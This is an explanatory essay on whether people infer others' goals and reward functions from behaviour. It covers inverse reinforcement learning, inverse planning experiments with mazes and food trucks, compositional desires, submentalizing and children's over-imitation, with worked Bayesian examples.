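# Do people infer reward functions from behaviour? The psychology of reading goals and learning ethical constraints

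## What it means to infer a reward function from behaviour

Cognitive scientists disagree about how people draw conclusions about one another from behaviour. According to one influential family of theories, an observer works back from a person's actions to the rewards and drawbacks that would make those actions sensible. Computer scientists have written programs that make much the same inference, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Rival theories give a larger role to copying, recognising familiar routines, or learning rules and social positions. Children and newcomers learn much of their ethics by watching other people, so the dispute also bears on how people learn what they must not do.

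Suppose a woman leaves her office at nine, walks past the café on the corner and buys coffee at another café five minutes further on. A new colleague sees her do this. He could conclude that she likes the coffee at the farther café enough to make up for the walk. He could form no opinion about her tastes and just copy her by going to that café at nine. He could decide that people at the firm are supposed to avoid the corner café. Or he could conclude that she takes the walk out of habit, without thinking about it.

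These readings lead to different predictions when something changes. Suppose the farther café closes for a week. If the woman just prefers its coffee, she will probably make do with the corner café. If the staff are boycotting the corner café, she will go without coffee. If she is following a routine, she may walk to the farther café before remembering that it is closed. If the man has only copied her, he won't know what to do next. Researchers call the woman the actor and the man the observer.

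### Rewards, policies and the inverse problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Its description of a decision has few parts. At each moment the agent is in some state, s, and takes an action, a, which leads with some probability to a new state. A reward function, r(s, a), attaches a number to each combination of state and action. A policy, π, is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each action, without any account of why. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

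r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

where the subscripts count moments in time and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the reward function as a simple function meant to define the agent's objective. The reward need not be money or pleasure. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of chess, where the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Drawbacks count as negative rewards. In the café example, we can count each minute of walking as −1, a coffee from the corner café as 5 and a coffee from the farther one as 12. The corner café is two minutes away and the farther one seven. Ignoring discounting, the total reward is 5 − 2 = 3 for the corner café and 12 − 7 = 5 for the farther one, so a woman with this reward function walks past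 the corner café.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works backwards from behaviour to rewards. Arora and Doshi (2018) define it as "the problem of modeling the preferences of another agent using its observed behavior". For example, a man who sees a woman pass the corner café and buy coffee five minutes farther on does not know how much she values either coffee. But if he assumes that she picks whatever is best for her, and that each minute of walking lowers her reward by 1, he can infer that the farther coffee gives her at least 5 more reward than the near one. He needs both assumptions because many different reward functions fit the same behaviour. If she enjoys the walk, she may like the farther coffee no better than the near one.

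A program could also skip the rewards and learn the policy directly from a record of the action the actor took in each state. Engineers call this imitation learning, and Rawat and Rust point out that it does not require assuming the actor's choices were good. IRL is more useful in new situations. If the café moves to another street, a policy learned from the woman's walks ("left at the bank, then straight on") is useless, but a reward function can still be used to choose a route, provided it is the right one and does not merely fit the old walks. Rawat and Rust describe a study that applied IRL to Google Maps data, fitting a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to capture how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. By the study's measure, the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

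### Goals, preferences, norms and ethical constraints

Everyday talk about what people "value" covers several things, including goals and preferences. A goal is a state of affairs the actor is trying to bring about, such as having a coffee before the ten o'clock meeting. A preference is a ranking of options, such as ranking the farther café's coffee above the corner café's. Someone either reaches a goal or doesn't, but preferences vary in strength, and a long enough walk will usually outweigh a preference for the farther café's coffee.

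A norm is a standard of behaviour that members of a group expect one another to follow and may enforce. If the office is boycotting the corner café, people will probably comment when a colleague brings in one of its paper cups. Many norms, such as which side of an escalator to stand on, have no moral content. An ethical constraint is a moral limit on how someone may pursue a goal. For example, the woman wants her coffee quickly, but she does not take a stranger's cup from the counter. Norms and ethical constraints often coincide, but not always. A lone vegetarian in a town of meat-eaters follows an ethical constraint that no group enforces, and an employee who thinks the boycott is silly may still follow it to avoid trouble.

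A modeller can write all of these into one reward function, with a bonus for coffee, a larger bonus for better coffee, a penalty for breaking the boycott and an enormous penalty for theft. This flexibility is a large part of the appeal, but it also means that a penalty of −50 looks the same whether it stands for distaste, fear of colleagues or moral conviction. Even within the field there is little agreement on what the numbers represent. The psychologist Jara-Ettinger, in *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning*, notes that modellers have interpreted reward functions as goals, as desires and as intentions tied to a particular context. He adds that a bare list of numbers hides the structure of ordinary desires. For example, a person may enjoy coffee only after eating, or like coffee with sugar but neither alone.

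### Where the question came from

Psychologists studied how people read one another long before anyone wrote an algorithm for it. They use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people, and to use them to explain and predict actions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* traces the research back to the 1940s. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people animations of moving geometric shapes, and almost all the viewers described the shapes as agents with motives and purposes. In 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief task. In its best-known version, a child watches a puppet called Sally put a toy in one place and leave the room. A second puppet moves the toy, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Four- and five-year-olds mostly name the place where Sally left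 it, but many three-year-olds name the place where the toy now is. Because the task is about beliefs and Sally's desire for her toy is a given, it provides little evidence of how a child would work out what she wants.

The computational version came from artificial intelligence, where Russell (1998) posed and named the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023) restate his formulation in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*. The input is measurements of an agent's behaviour over time, in a variety of circumstances, together with its sensory inputs if needed and a model of its environment if one is available. The task is to determine the reward function the agent is optimising. Russell had in mind living creatures, whose reward functions can't be observed directly, as well as machines. His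 three-page abstract cites studies of how horses change from a trot to a gallop and how bees forage.

Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell published the first algorithms for the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They proposed using them to acquire a skill from a demonstrator and for "ascertaining the reward function being optimized by a natural system". In a longer passage that Rawat and Rust quote, Ng and Russell mention reinforcement learning and related methods as "potential models for human and animal learning". They suggest that people and animals may learn from rewards, and that a scientist who wants to test this must first find out what the rewards are. Here it is the scientist who infers the rewards, and whether ordinary people infer one another's is a separate question. Economists had been estimating preferences from sequences of choices since well before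 1998, and Rawat and Rust show that the two fields have arrived at closely related equations.

Jara-Ettinger's review uses inverse reinforcement learning to explain how people understand each other. On this account, an observer has something like a reinforcement learning model of the other person, in which a model of the world represents her beliefs and a reward function represents her desires. The observer runs the model forwards to predict what she will do and inverts it to infer what she thinks or wants. In Jara-Ettinger's example, someone waits at a coffee shop for a friend who does not appear, remembers that the shop has a second branch next to the friend's office, and concludes that she is probably there. The inference changes the observer's view of what the friend believes, but not the assumption that she wants to meet for coffee.

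### Three claims that need separating

Writers on this subject easily slide between three claims:

- the modelling claim, that observers model actors as reward maximisers;
- the choice claim, that observers decide what to do themselves by inferring rewards;
- the values claim, that people's values are in fact reward functions.

The modelling claim can hold where the choice claim fails. The new employee may be quite sure that the woman walks further because she loves the coffee, and still go to the corner café because his manager has told new staff to stay close to their desks. He understands her behaviour in terms of rewards, but his own choice follows an instruction. The reverse is also possible, at least if "inferring rewards" covers any guess about how good an option will be. After a few weeks in the area, he may have learned that a long queue means good coffee, and so join long queues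 without thinking about what the people in them want. *Learning from other minds* criticises a literature on social learning for treating social information this way, as a "lean, reward-predictive cue". It argues that people can draw flexible conclusions from a single observation because they have a model of how other minds produce behaviour.

The modelling claim can also be true while the values claim is false. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, distinguish models of how people make decisions from models of how people interpret the decisions of others. They say the assumption that people decide rationally is false, and that psychologists since the 1970s have documented choices that violate its axioms. This doesn't refute the values claim, since a person could have a reward function and pursue it badly. Observers may still rely on the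 assumption. Suppose the woman avoids the corner café because she promised her sister never to buy anything there. The man thinks she prefers the other café's coffee, and he still predicts her morning walk correctly. Jara-Ettinger suggests that theory of mind may succeed because it only approximates how people choose. Conversely, the values claim could be true and the modelling claim false if the woman weighs taste against minutes as in the sum above, but the man thinks of her only as one of the nine o'clock regulars.

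The choice claim and the values claim could each be true without the other. The man might try the farther café because he infers from the woman's detour that its coffee is better. He has then chosen by inferring a reward, even though she made the detour because of a promise. And in a town where everybody had a tidy reward function, newcomers might still copy their neighbours without inferring anything, because copying is quick and usually turns out well.

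In its weak form, the values claim is only that a reward function can describe a person's choices. Expected utility theory, the economists' standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, gives conditions for this. *Information Theory for Agents in Artificial Intelligence, Psychology, and Economics* explains that if someone's preferences obey certain axioms of consistency, stay stable over time and show in behaviour, an observer can represent them with a utility function, the economists' counterpart of a reward function. The person need not have or use such a function, only behave as though they did. For example, the Google Maps model can describe drivers' choices without each driver carrying its 360 million parameters about roads. Philosophers dispute the stronger claim that a person's values consist in a reward function.

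Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. Jara-Ettinger reports that IRL models produce human-like judgements about an agent's goals, beliefs, desires and helpfulness in simple two-dimensional displays. Such results support the modelling claim, but they don't show what the viewers would have done in the agent's place or what real people's values are like.

There are four views on these claims. The inverse planning view holds that observers infer mental states by inverting a model of how a roughly rational actor chooses; *The Naïve Utility Calculus* proposes that people assume from a young age that others maximise the rewards they expect relative to the costs. A simpler view holds that observers mostly copy actions or match them to a script, a routine that people follow without deliberating each time, and seldom need to work out what anyone wants. A third view holds that observers chiefly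 learn rules and roles, and so interpret the behaviour of a cashier or a judge by what someone in that position ought to do. The fourth holds that human values are not reward functions, whatever observers may assume.

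## The view that observers work back from choices to costs and rewards

According to the inverse planning view, the man who sees his colleague walk past the corner café already has a rough idea that people go where they get the most reward for their effort. So he can ask which tastes would have sent her to the farther café. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe, Joshua Tenenbaum, Julian Jara-Ettinger, Alan Jern and Charles Kemp are among the researchers who have worked this idea out in most detail. They use a forward model to predict a person's likely choices from her rewards and costs. They then use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, to infer her rewards from the choice she made.

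A forward model can work in places the observer has never seen. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, contrast it with older computer models, which either assumed how likely each action was under each goal or estimated this from a large collection of recorded behaviour. A man who relied on such records would have to watch many coffee lovers on this street before he could infer anything from one woman's walk. If he instead assumes that people try to get what they want without wasting effort, he can work out what a coffee lover would do on any street whose layout he knows.

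### From tastes to choices and back again

In the forward model, the utility of an option is its reward minus its cost:

U(a) = R(a) − C(a)

An observer who expected people always to pick the option with the highest utility would be at a loss whenever someone did something slightly odd. Modellers therefore usually assume a softmax choice rule, which makes better options more likely without making any option impossible:

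P(a) = exp(β U(a)) / Σ exp(β U(a′))

The sum runs over all the options a′ open to the person. The number β sets how reliably she picks the best one. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at high values she almost always picks the best option. Ruiz-Serra and Harré interpret β as the level of rationality the observer attributes to her.

Suppose the walk to the farther café costs the woman 3 and the walk to the corner café costs her 1, in the same units as her enjoyment of the coffee. The man considers two hypotheses. On the first, she much prefers the farther café's coffee, which has a reward of 5 against 1 for the corner café's. On the second, she likes both coffees equally, and each has a reward of 3. With β = 1, the forward model gives these probabilities:

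- If she prefers the farther café's coffee, her utilities are 5 − 3 = 2 for the farther café and 1 − 1 = 0 for the corner one. She goes to the farther café with probability e² / (e² + e⁰), or about 0.88.
- If she likes both equally, her utilities are 3 − 3 = 0 and 3 − 1 = 2. She goes to the farther café with probability e⁰ / (e⁰ + e²), or about 0.12.

The man starts out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely. Once he has seen her go to the farther café, Bayes' rule gives the probability that she prefers its coffee:

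(0.88 × 0.5) / (0.88 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.5) ≈ 0.88

One walk has raised his probability from 0.50 to 0.88, and a second walk the next morning would raise it to 0.98. If he had started out believing that only one person in ten cares that much about coffee, the first walk would have raised it only to 0.45. If he had started at 0.50 but thought her an erratic chooser, with β = 0.5, it would have risen only to 0.73.

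The distance also affects how much he learns. If both cafés were next door, at a cost of 1 each, a woman who liked them equally would pick either with probability 0.5, and the same choice would raise the probability of the first hypothesis only to 0.66. A choice is better evidence of liking when it takes effort, which is the central idea of the naïve utility calculus. Liu (2021) calls cost and reward "separable causes of action". So if the woman settles for the corner café in heavy rain, the man can attribute this to the walk without changing his opinion of her tastes. Liu and Spelke (2017) cite evidence that by the age of five, children assume that other people plan to maximise utility. What infants assume is still disputed.

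The man can also use his inferences to predict what she will do in a new situation. Suppose the farther café opens a branch beside the corner one, so that both now cost 1 to reach. If he weights the forward model's prediction under each hypothesis by how likely he now thinks that hypothesis is, he gets a probability of 0.92 that she will choose the new branch.

### Aliens in mazes

To test whether people's judgements follow this pattern, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people at MIT short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze. They told the participants that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three places marked A, B and C. Each animation stopped before the alien arrived, and the participants rated how likely each destination was. In the model, every step has a small cost until the alien reaches its goal, so a rational alien takes the shortest route, but the softmax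 rule allows for some departures from that route.

A wall stood between the alien and two of the destinations, A and B. When the wall was solid, the shortest way to either led around it, and participants who saw the alien go around thought A and B about equally likely. When the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B, the same detour made participants doubt that the alien was going to B, since an alien heading there would have used the gap. The inverse planning model makes the same inference because it compares the path the alien took with the paths the alien could have taken.

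Baker and colleagues tried several versions of the model, which differ in the kinds of goals an alien can have. In the simplest, the alien has one goal and keeps it. In another, it can change its goal on the way, and in a third, it can stop somewhere else first. They compared these versions with a rule of thumb that needs no planning model, which is that the alien is probably going to whatever it last moved towards.

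They ran two more experiments. In one, 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path and judged where the alien had been heading at an earlier point. In the other, 23 people watched up to four journeys by the same alien and then predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. Some of these aliens repeatedly veered off to the same empty spot. The table gives the correlations between each model's predictions and the average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The researchers set each model's parameters using part of the data and tested it on the rest.

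| Task | One fixed goal | Changing goals | Stops on the way | Last movement only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is it going? | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Where was it going earlier? | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Which route will it take next? | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

In the first task, the rule of thumb predicts the participants' ratings almost as well as the best planning model, because an alien whose goal is B is usually moving towards B. The two make different predictions only in the few cases where the last steps fit A and B equally well but the alien had earlier ignored the gap. In those cases the participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, as the planning models predict, while the rule of thumb predicts about equal ratings. The evidence for inverse planning in this task therefore comes from a small share of the trials. The third task distinguishes the models much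 more clearly. An observer who attends only to the last movement has no reason to expect the alien to make the same detour from a new starting place, but the participants did expect it.

One planning model best matches participants' ratings in the first two tasks and another does in the third, so a sceptic might also object that the theory can fit anything if one picks the right kind of goal afterwards. Baker and colleagues answer this by calculating, without using the ratings, which model best explains the aliens' movements in each experiment taken as a whole. Each time, it was the model that also matched the participants best. People may therefore infer from an alien's behaviour what sort of goals it has as well as which goal it is pursuing.

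### Food trucks and mistaken beliefs

The aliens in the mazes could see everything, so observers did not have to infer what they believed, but real people often act on false beliefs. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, studied this harder problem using a story about a student choosing lunch. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, serve a campus with only two parking spots. The student leaves his office and sees the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and around a building until he can see the far spot, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be there, even though that truck never appears in the scene.

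To reach this conclusion, an observer has to work out the student's beliefs and desires together. The walk around the building makes sense if he loves Mexican food and thinks there is some chance of finding it, or if he likes it only a little better than Korean food and is almost sure that it is there. The model therefore extends Bayes' rule to all the unknowns at once:

Pr(B₀, B₁, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

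The last factor is the observer's starting opinion about the student's first beliefs B₀, his desires D and the situation S. Pr(P | S) is the chance that the student sees P from where he stands in that situation. Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) is the chance that he revises his beliefs from B₀ to B₁ after seeing P. Pr(A | B₁, D) is the forward model, the chance that someone with beliefs B₁ and desires D would take action A. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".

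In the first experiment, 16 people watched scenes of this kind and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had at first believed was in the far spot. In the second, 176 people recruited online watched a person search three hallways for a food cart and had to work out where the carts were without seeing them. They knew that he liked Afghani food best, then Burmese, then Colombian, and that the Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed. If he looked into the north hall, then the west hall, and came back to the north hall to eat, participants mostly concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north hall and the Afghani cart was in the west hall, evidently closed.

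Baker and colleagues compared the full model with two simplified versions, one in which the actor always knows the truth and one in which walking takes no effort. They also built a cue-based model, which links the actor's movements directly to the ratings without modelling his mind, on the principle that a person who walks towards something probably wants it.

| Model | What he wants | What he believed | Where the carts are |
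|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Actor always knows the truth | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The cue-based model predicts the ratings of beliefs as well as the full model does, but the researchers had to fit its weights to the participants' answers, ten in the first experiment and 48 new ones in the second. Even then, it does much worse than the full model on the other two questions. The two cut-down versions are more informative. The version without costs fails almost completely on beliefs, because if walking is free, a trip around the building is little evidence of what the student expected to find there.

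The high figure for desires in effect reflects seven successful tests of the model, rather than one for each of the 73 scenes in the analysis. The scenes fall into seven broad types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back. Participants' ratings of desires differed between types but hardly at all within them. Once Baker and colleagues took the type into account, the model's finer predictions had no detectable relation to these ratings, though they did help to predict ratings of beliefs.

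### Choices without movement, and movement with a body

Most choices, unlike a walk to lunch, leave no path to observe. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, showed participants 47 choices that other people had made and asked them to rank these by how strongly each suggested a liking for a particular item. The participants' inferences agreed with predictions made by inverting a model of decision-making. A second experiment replicated and extended a 1974 study by Newtson.

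On this account, an observer should consider what a person gives up as well as what she takes. Suppose the woman can have either a bag with a cinnamon bun and three other pastries or an empty bag. She will take the full one whether or not she likes cinnamon buns, so the observer learns almost nothing about whether she does. If she takes a single cinnamon bun over a bag of three other pastries, she probably likes cinnamon buns a great deal. An observer could also reach these conclusions by adding up surface features of the choice, with no model of how the chooser decided. Existing data were not detailed enough to distinguish the two explanations, so Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2011), in *Evaluating computational models of preference learning*, devised a task to do so. The results favoured inverse decision-making.

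Another extension takes the actor's body into account. Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, point out that earlier models reduce people to points on a grid, which would be little help in planning a route for someone in a wheelchair. Their model represents hands, blocks, weight and gravity, and measures the cost of a plan by the kinetic energy of the movements. Sixty participants looked at piles of toy blocks. In some trials they saw an actor's first move and judged which of two structures the actor was building. In others they saw the blocks at the start and end and judged which of two first moves the actor had made.

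The model's preferences correlated with the participants' at 0.88. Shah and colleagues also tested a version of the model without gravity, rules of thumb based on the distances between blocks, and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.0, which newer models have since replaced. All of these did worse. In one problem, removing a red block lets the blocks resting on it fall into their final places, so the builder doesn't have to move them. Someone who ignored gravity would miss why this is a good first move. The study extends the idea of cost from path length to physical effort, but its goals are still as simple as those in the mazes, since each is a single final arrangement of the blocks.

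### Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning

Jara-Ettinger brings work of this kind together by proposing that theory of mind is inverse reinforcement learning. Ruiz-Serra and Harré add that, in such a model, the other person's beliefs correspond to the model's account of how actions change the world and how much of the world she can see.

Put this way, the everyday task is harder than the standard engineering one, in which the program is given a model of how the world works and a set of recorded demonstrations. Someone watching the hungry student sees only one lunchtime walk and doesn't know what the student believes.

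Another difference is in the reward function, which Jara-Ettinger says has structure that a list of numbers leaves out. A second breakfast is worth little after the first, and someone who wants to exercise and then shower before work won't be satisfied with the reverse order. The models in the maze and food-truck studies can't express such desires directly, because each desire they represent has only one object, such as a place or a truck.

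Jara-Ettinger and three colleagues tried to fix this in *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires* (Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues, 2017). Their model treats a desire as a small formula that joins simple goals with "and", "or" and "then", such as "coffee and milk, or else tea, and then a scone". The model lists every sequence of steps that would satisfy the formula and assumes the person chooses among them by the softmax rule, with lower-cost sequences more likely. As before, an observer inverts the model, this time with a starting preference for shorter formulas.

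Suppose a woman goes to the bakery and then to the café, and both orders would have been equally convenient. If she wanted "bakery and café", she could have gone in either order, so the chance of seeing this one was a half. If she wanted "bakery then café", the chance was 1. The observed order therefore favours the ordered desire by two to one. If she does the same thing the next day, the ratio becomes four to one.

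Velez-Ginorio and colleagues tested the model on 33 people, who saw maps of an actor's journeys to one or more of three locations, over one day or two, and rated possible desires. The model's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.92. The correlation was 0.80 for a simpler model with the same formulas, which checks only whether the journey satisfies each desire, not how likely the desire made that journey. Participants who saw the same order on both days became more confident that the order mattered, as only the full model predicts.

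The experiment shows that people can understand structured desires and compare them sensibly. It offers weaker evidence that they would think of such desires unprompted, because the three candidates that participants rated in each trial were the model's top three. The model also combines desires using only "and", "or" and "then", while Velez-Ginorio and colleagues expect that people also use "if", "any" and "not". Without "not", the model cannot express a wish for coffee from anywhere except the café that the office is boycotting.

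These results are compatible with the idea that observers attribute reward functions. A modeller can always describe the situation more fully, so that "at the café, having been to the bakery" and "at the café, not having been to the bakery" count as different states with different rewards. In this broad sense the woman still maximises a reward function. But the number of states grows very quickly, and an observer who kept a separate reward for each would need to see far more behaviour than people seem to need. Observers more likely attribute a few structured desires, from which a reward function could be calculated.

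### Whether people do the calculation

A model can predict people's judgements closely even if people do nothing like its calculation in their heads. Much of the evidence above consists of correlations with average ratings, which can hide how individuals judge. If two thirds of the participants are certain that the alien is going to A and the rest are certain that it is going to B, the average rating for A is 0.67, which looks like a careful probability estimate even though no participant made it.

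The modellers largely accept the point. In the food-truck study, Baker and colleagues describe their theory as computational-level, the vision scientist David Marr's term for a theory that specifies which problem people solve and what a good answer looks like, but not the steps by which they get there. Shah and colleagues say the same of the block-building model. Exact planning under uncertainty takes too much computation in all but small problems, so people must use short cuts. Baker and colleagues suggest that an observer might first guess the student's desires without assuming anything in particular about his beliefs, and then use those desires to infer his beliefs.

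This reply makes the theory harder to refute, but it can still be tested. If people's judgements ignored costs, or the routes an actor could have taken and didn't, the theory would be wrong even at this level. The gap in the wall and the model without walking costs test this. Response times also give some evidence that the difficulty people experience resembles the difficulty in the model. In the block-building study, participants answered faster when the model assigned one option a much higher probability than the other, with a correlation of −0.54, but this result comes from only 17 distinct problems.

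The fits also don't show what kind of model observers use. Observers may have a theory that people act rationally, or they may have no theory and instead imagine themselves in the woman's place and see what they would do, relying on the same mental processes they use to plan their own actions. Baker and colleagues say that the maze results are compatible with both. They propose distinguishing the two by measuring how observers plan in a task and checking whether this predicts how they interpret others in the same task.

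This view does not require people to be rational. In the food-truck paper, Baker and colleagues suggest that people may well move efficiently when they walk to get food, an ancient and simple problem, and then expect others to be just as rational in areas where they are not. They think this may be why psychologists' demonstrations of irrational choice surprise people so much. The experiments provide little evidence about how observers interpret behaviour that looks pointless. Baker and colleagues left five of the 78 food-truck scenes out of their analysis because the actor's behaviour did not fit the assumption of rationality, and Velez-Ginorio and colleagues removed ten candidate trials for the same reason before the experiment began.

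The larger limitation is that the researchers mostly supplied the possible explanations. Participants in the first maze experiments knew that the alien wanted to reach A, B or C. Those in the food-truck study chose among three cuisines, and those in the block-building study between two structures or two moves. Outside the laboratory, observers have to think of the explanations themselves, and their conclusions depend heavily on which ones occur to them. Suppose the man in the café example thinks of a third hypothesis, that the woman likes both coffees equally, at 3 each, but her colleagues are boycotting the corner café and their disapproval would cost her 4. Her utilities are then 0 for the farther café and −2 for the corner one, so she goes to the farther café with probability 0.88, the same as if she preferred its coffee. If he initially considers all three hypotheses equally likely, the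 probability that she prefers the farther café's coffee ends up at 0.47 instead of 0.88.

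## The view that observers copy actions and recognise routines

Some psychologists and computer scientists think that people make many of their everyday predictions by recognising routines. On this view, people can also learn a great deal from others without working out what anyone finds rewarding. By his third week at the firm, the man has stopped wondering why his colleague walks past the corner café. At nine o'clock he expects her to put on her coat and go to the farther one, and he is nearly always right. He may have forgotten what he once concluded about her taste in coffee, or never have concluded anything.

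One argument for this view is that inverse planning takes a lot of computation. To use Bayes' rule, an observer has to know how likely the action is under each hypothesis, which means solving the actor's planning problem once per hypothesis. Two hypotheses about coffee need only two short calculations. But if the woman could be heading for any of 20 places, and may believe each of ten shops to be open or closed, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of beliefs. That makes 20 × 1,024 = 20,480 combinations of belief and destination, each of which needs a plan. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, give the example of someone stepping onto a pedestrian crossing. A driver can rely on knowing that people who step onto a crossing usually walk to the other side, without working out where the pedestrian is going or what she believes.

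### Counting, cues and submentalizing

The simplest alternative is to count how often people have done something before. If the man has seen his colleague go to the farther café on 18 of the last 20 mornings, he can estimate a 0.9 probability that she will go there tomorrow, whatever he thinks of the coffee. Counting also works for strangers. A customer who has heard dozens of cashiers ask "receipt?" expects the next one to ask too. Counting gives no guidance in a situation without precedent, such as the morning a third café opens, but most mornings are much like earlier ones.

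Observers can also rely on what they see at the moment, since people tend to look at and turn towards things they are about to use. In the first maze experiment, a rule that the alien is heading for whatever it last moved towards predicted people's ratings almost as well as the best planning model.

Heyes (2014), in *Submentalizing*, argues that general processes of attention, memory and spatial coding, which are not specifically social, can produce much of the behaviour that seems to come from thinking about mental states. She calls this "submentalizing" and uses the idea to challenge the claim that adults automatically keep track of what other people see, intend and believe.

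In one task researchers have used to support that claim, participants see a picture of a figure in a room, with dots on the wall in front of it, on the wall behind it, or on both. They have to confirm how many dots they themselves can see. They are slower when some of the dots are behind the figure, as though they automatically registered that it sees fewer dots than they do. Heyes suggests that the figure merely draws attention to the side it faces, so the number of dots there interferes with the total. When she and her colleagues replaced the figure with an arrow, the delay was about as long.

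In another task, two people sit side by side and each presses a button for one colour. Each responds faster when their colour appears on their own side of the screen, an effect that usually disappears when someone does the same half of the task alone. Some researchers concluded that people represent their partner's intentions. Another team then found the effect with no partner present, only a metal box with a moving brush attached.

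Heyes reinterprets five lines of evidence, and the others have less support of this kind. Her explanations for the two that concern false beliefs, distraction and forgetting, are plausible, but she offers no experiment that tests them directly. She also accepts that people can think about mental states when they have time, as participants in the food-truck study did when they rated a student's desires and beliefs. Her argument applies mainly to fast exchanges, such as two people carrying a sofa. They need to track where each other's bodies are, but Heyes doubts that representing each other's intentions as well would help them carry it better.

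### Copying steps that do nothing

An observer can copy an action without predicting anything. In a study reported in 2005, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed three- and four-year-old children and young chimpanzees how to get a treat out of a puzzle box. The box had a door on one side, a bolt across the top and the food in a tube behind the door (New York Times, 2005). Some of the steps in the demonstration did nothing. When the box was opaque, both children and chimpanzees tended to copy every step, which was sensible because they could not see what each one did. When the box was transparent, the chimpanzees left out the useless steps, but the children still performed them. Psychologists call this over-imitation, and Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues review 54 studies of it in *‘Over-imitation’*.

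Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, tried to stop children from copying useless actions. They first trained 63 children aged three to five to spot such actions. An experimenter would tap a jar with a feather, then unscrew the lid to take out a toy dinosaur, and he praised the children for saying that the feather was unnecessary. He then took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, largely transparent object, again with a useless step, and left the room after telling the child to get the turtle out "however you want". On all three test objects, many more of these children performed the useless step than children in a comparison group who had not watched him. The children who had done best in training copied just as much as the others.

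Lyons and colleagues then told the children that the experiment was over and asked them, as a favour to a busy adult, to check whether the turtles were back in place. The children copied less on one object, though still more than the comparison group, and showed no detectable drop on the other two. In a further experiment, the researchers warned 29 new children that the adult might do something "silly and extra" and told them to leave it out, but this made no detectable difference.

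Adults over-imitate too, even outside the laboratory. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, put a puzzle box among the public exhibits at Edinburgh Zoo. As visitors approached, a team member posing as another visitor opened the box, using some unnecessary steps. Most of the children and adults who then tried it copied all of these steps, although they did not know they were in an experiment.

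Copying can increase with age, even as children learn to reason about goals. Hoehl and colleagues report that on one widely used box, 23-month-olds copied almost none of the useless steps and adults copied nearly all of them. Culture affects when this increase happens. Among the Aka, a hunter-gatherer people in the Central African Republic, children aged four to seven hardly over-imitated, although adults did.

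### Infants who copy selectively

György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király (2002) found that younger children can be more discriminating. They showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a lamp by touching it with her head. The infants tended not to copy the head movement when her hands were occupied, but copied it more often when her hands were free. Gergely and colleagues proposed that the infants took busy hands to explain why the adult used her head, and inferred that an adult with free hands must have had some other reason. Infants who reason this way compare what someone did with what she could have done, as did the participants who noticed the gap in the maze wall.

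Later studies found this selectivity in a narrower range of conditions. Hoehl and colleagues describe work by Király, Gergely and Csibra in which 14-month-olds copied the head movement more when the adult was communicating with them than when they just happened to see her, although she was also at a different distance. Gellén and Buttelmann gave the same task to children aged 14 to 36 months and found that the selectivity disappeared during the second year. The older children copied the adult whether or not something had forced her to act as she did, often looking at her as they did so. Even the 14-month-olds may not have been thinking about the adult's reasons. An adult with busy hands looks different from one with free hands, and this difference might affect what infants attend to, as in the tasks Heyes discusses.

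### Why children over-imitate

Lyons and colleagues think that over-imitating children are mistaken about how the object works, because they see an adult deliberately pull a bolt and automatically conclude that the bolt matters. To test this, they built an object in two halves, with the useless step on one half and the turtle in the other. Children often copied the step when a connector joined the halves. When a gap separated the halves, so that the step could not affect the turtle, children performed it no more often than children who had seen no demonstration. A general urge to copy would not explain the difference, though the comparison included only 29 children.

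This explanation resembles inverse planning. If people don't waste effort, an adult who pulls a bolt probably needs to. Consistent with this, children do not copy useless actions that look accidental. When they do copy what an adult does to an object, they don't always copy exactly how the adult moves. On one object, the adult turned a cage by an awkward handle near its centre, and 78 per cent of the children who copied this useless turn found an easier way to do it.

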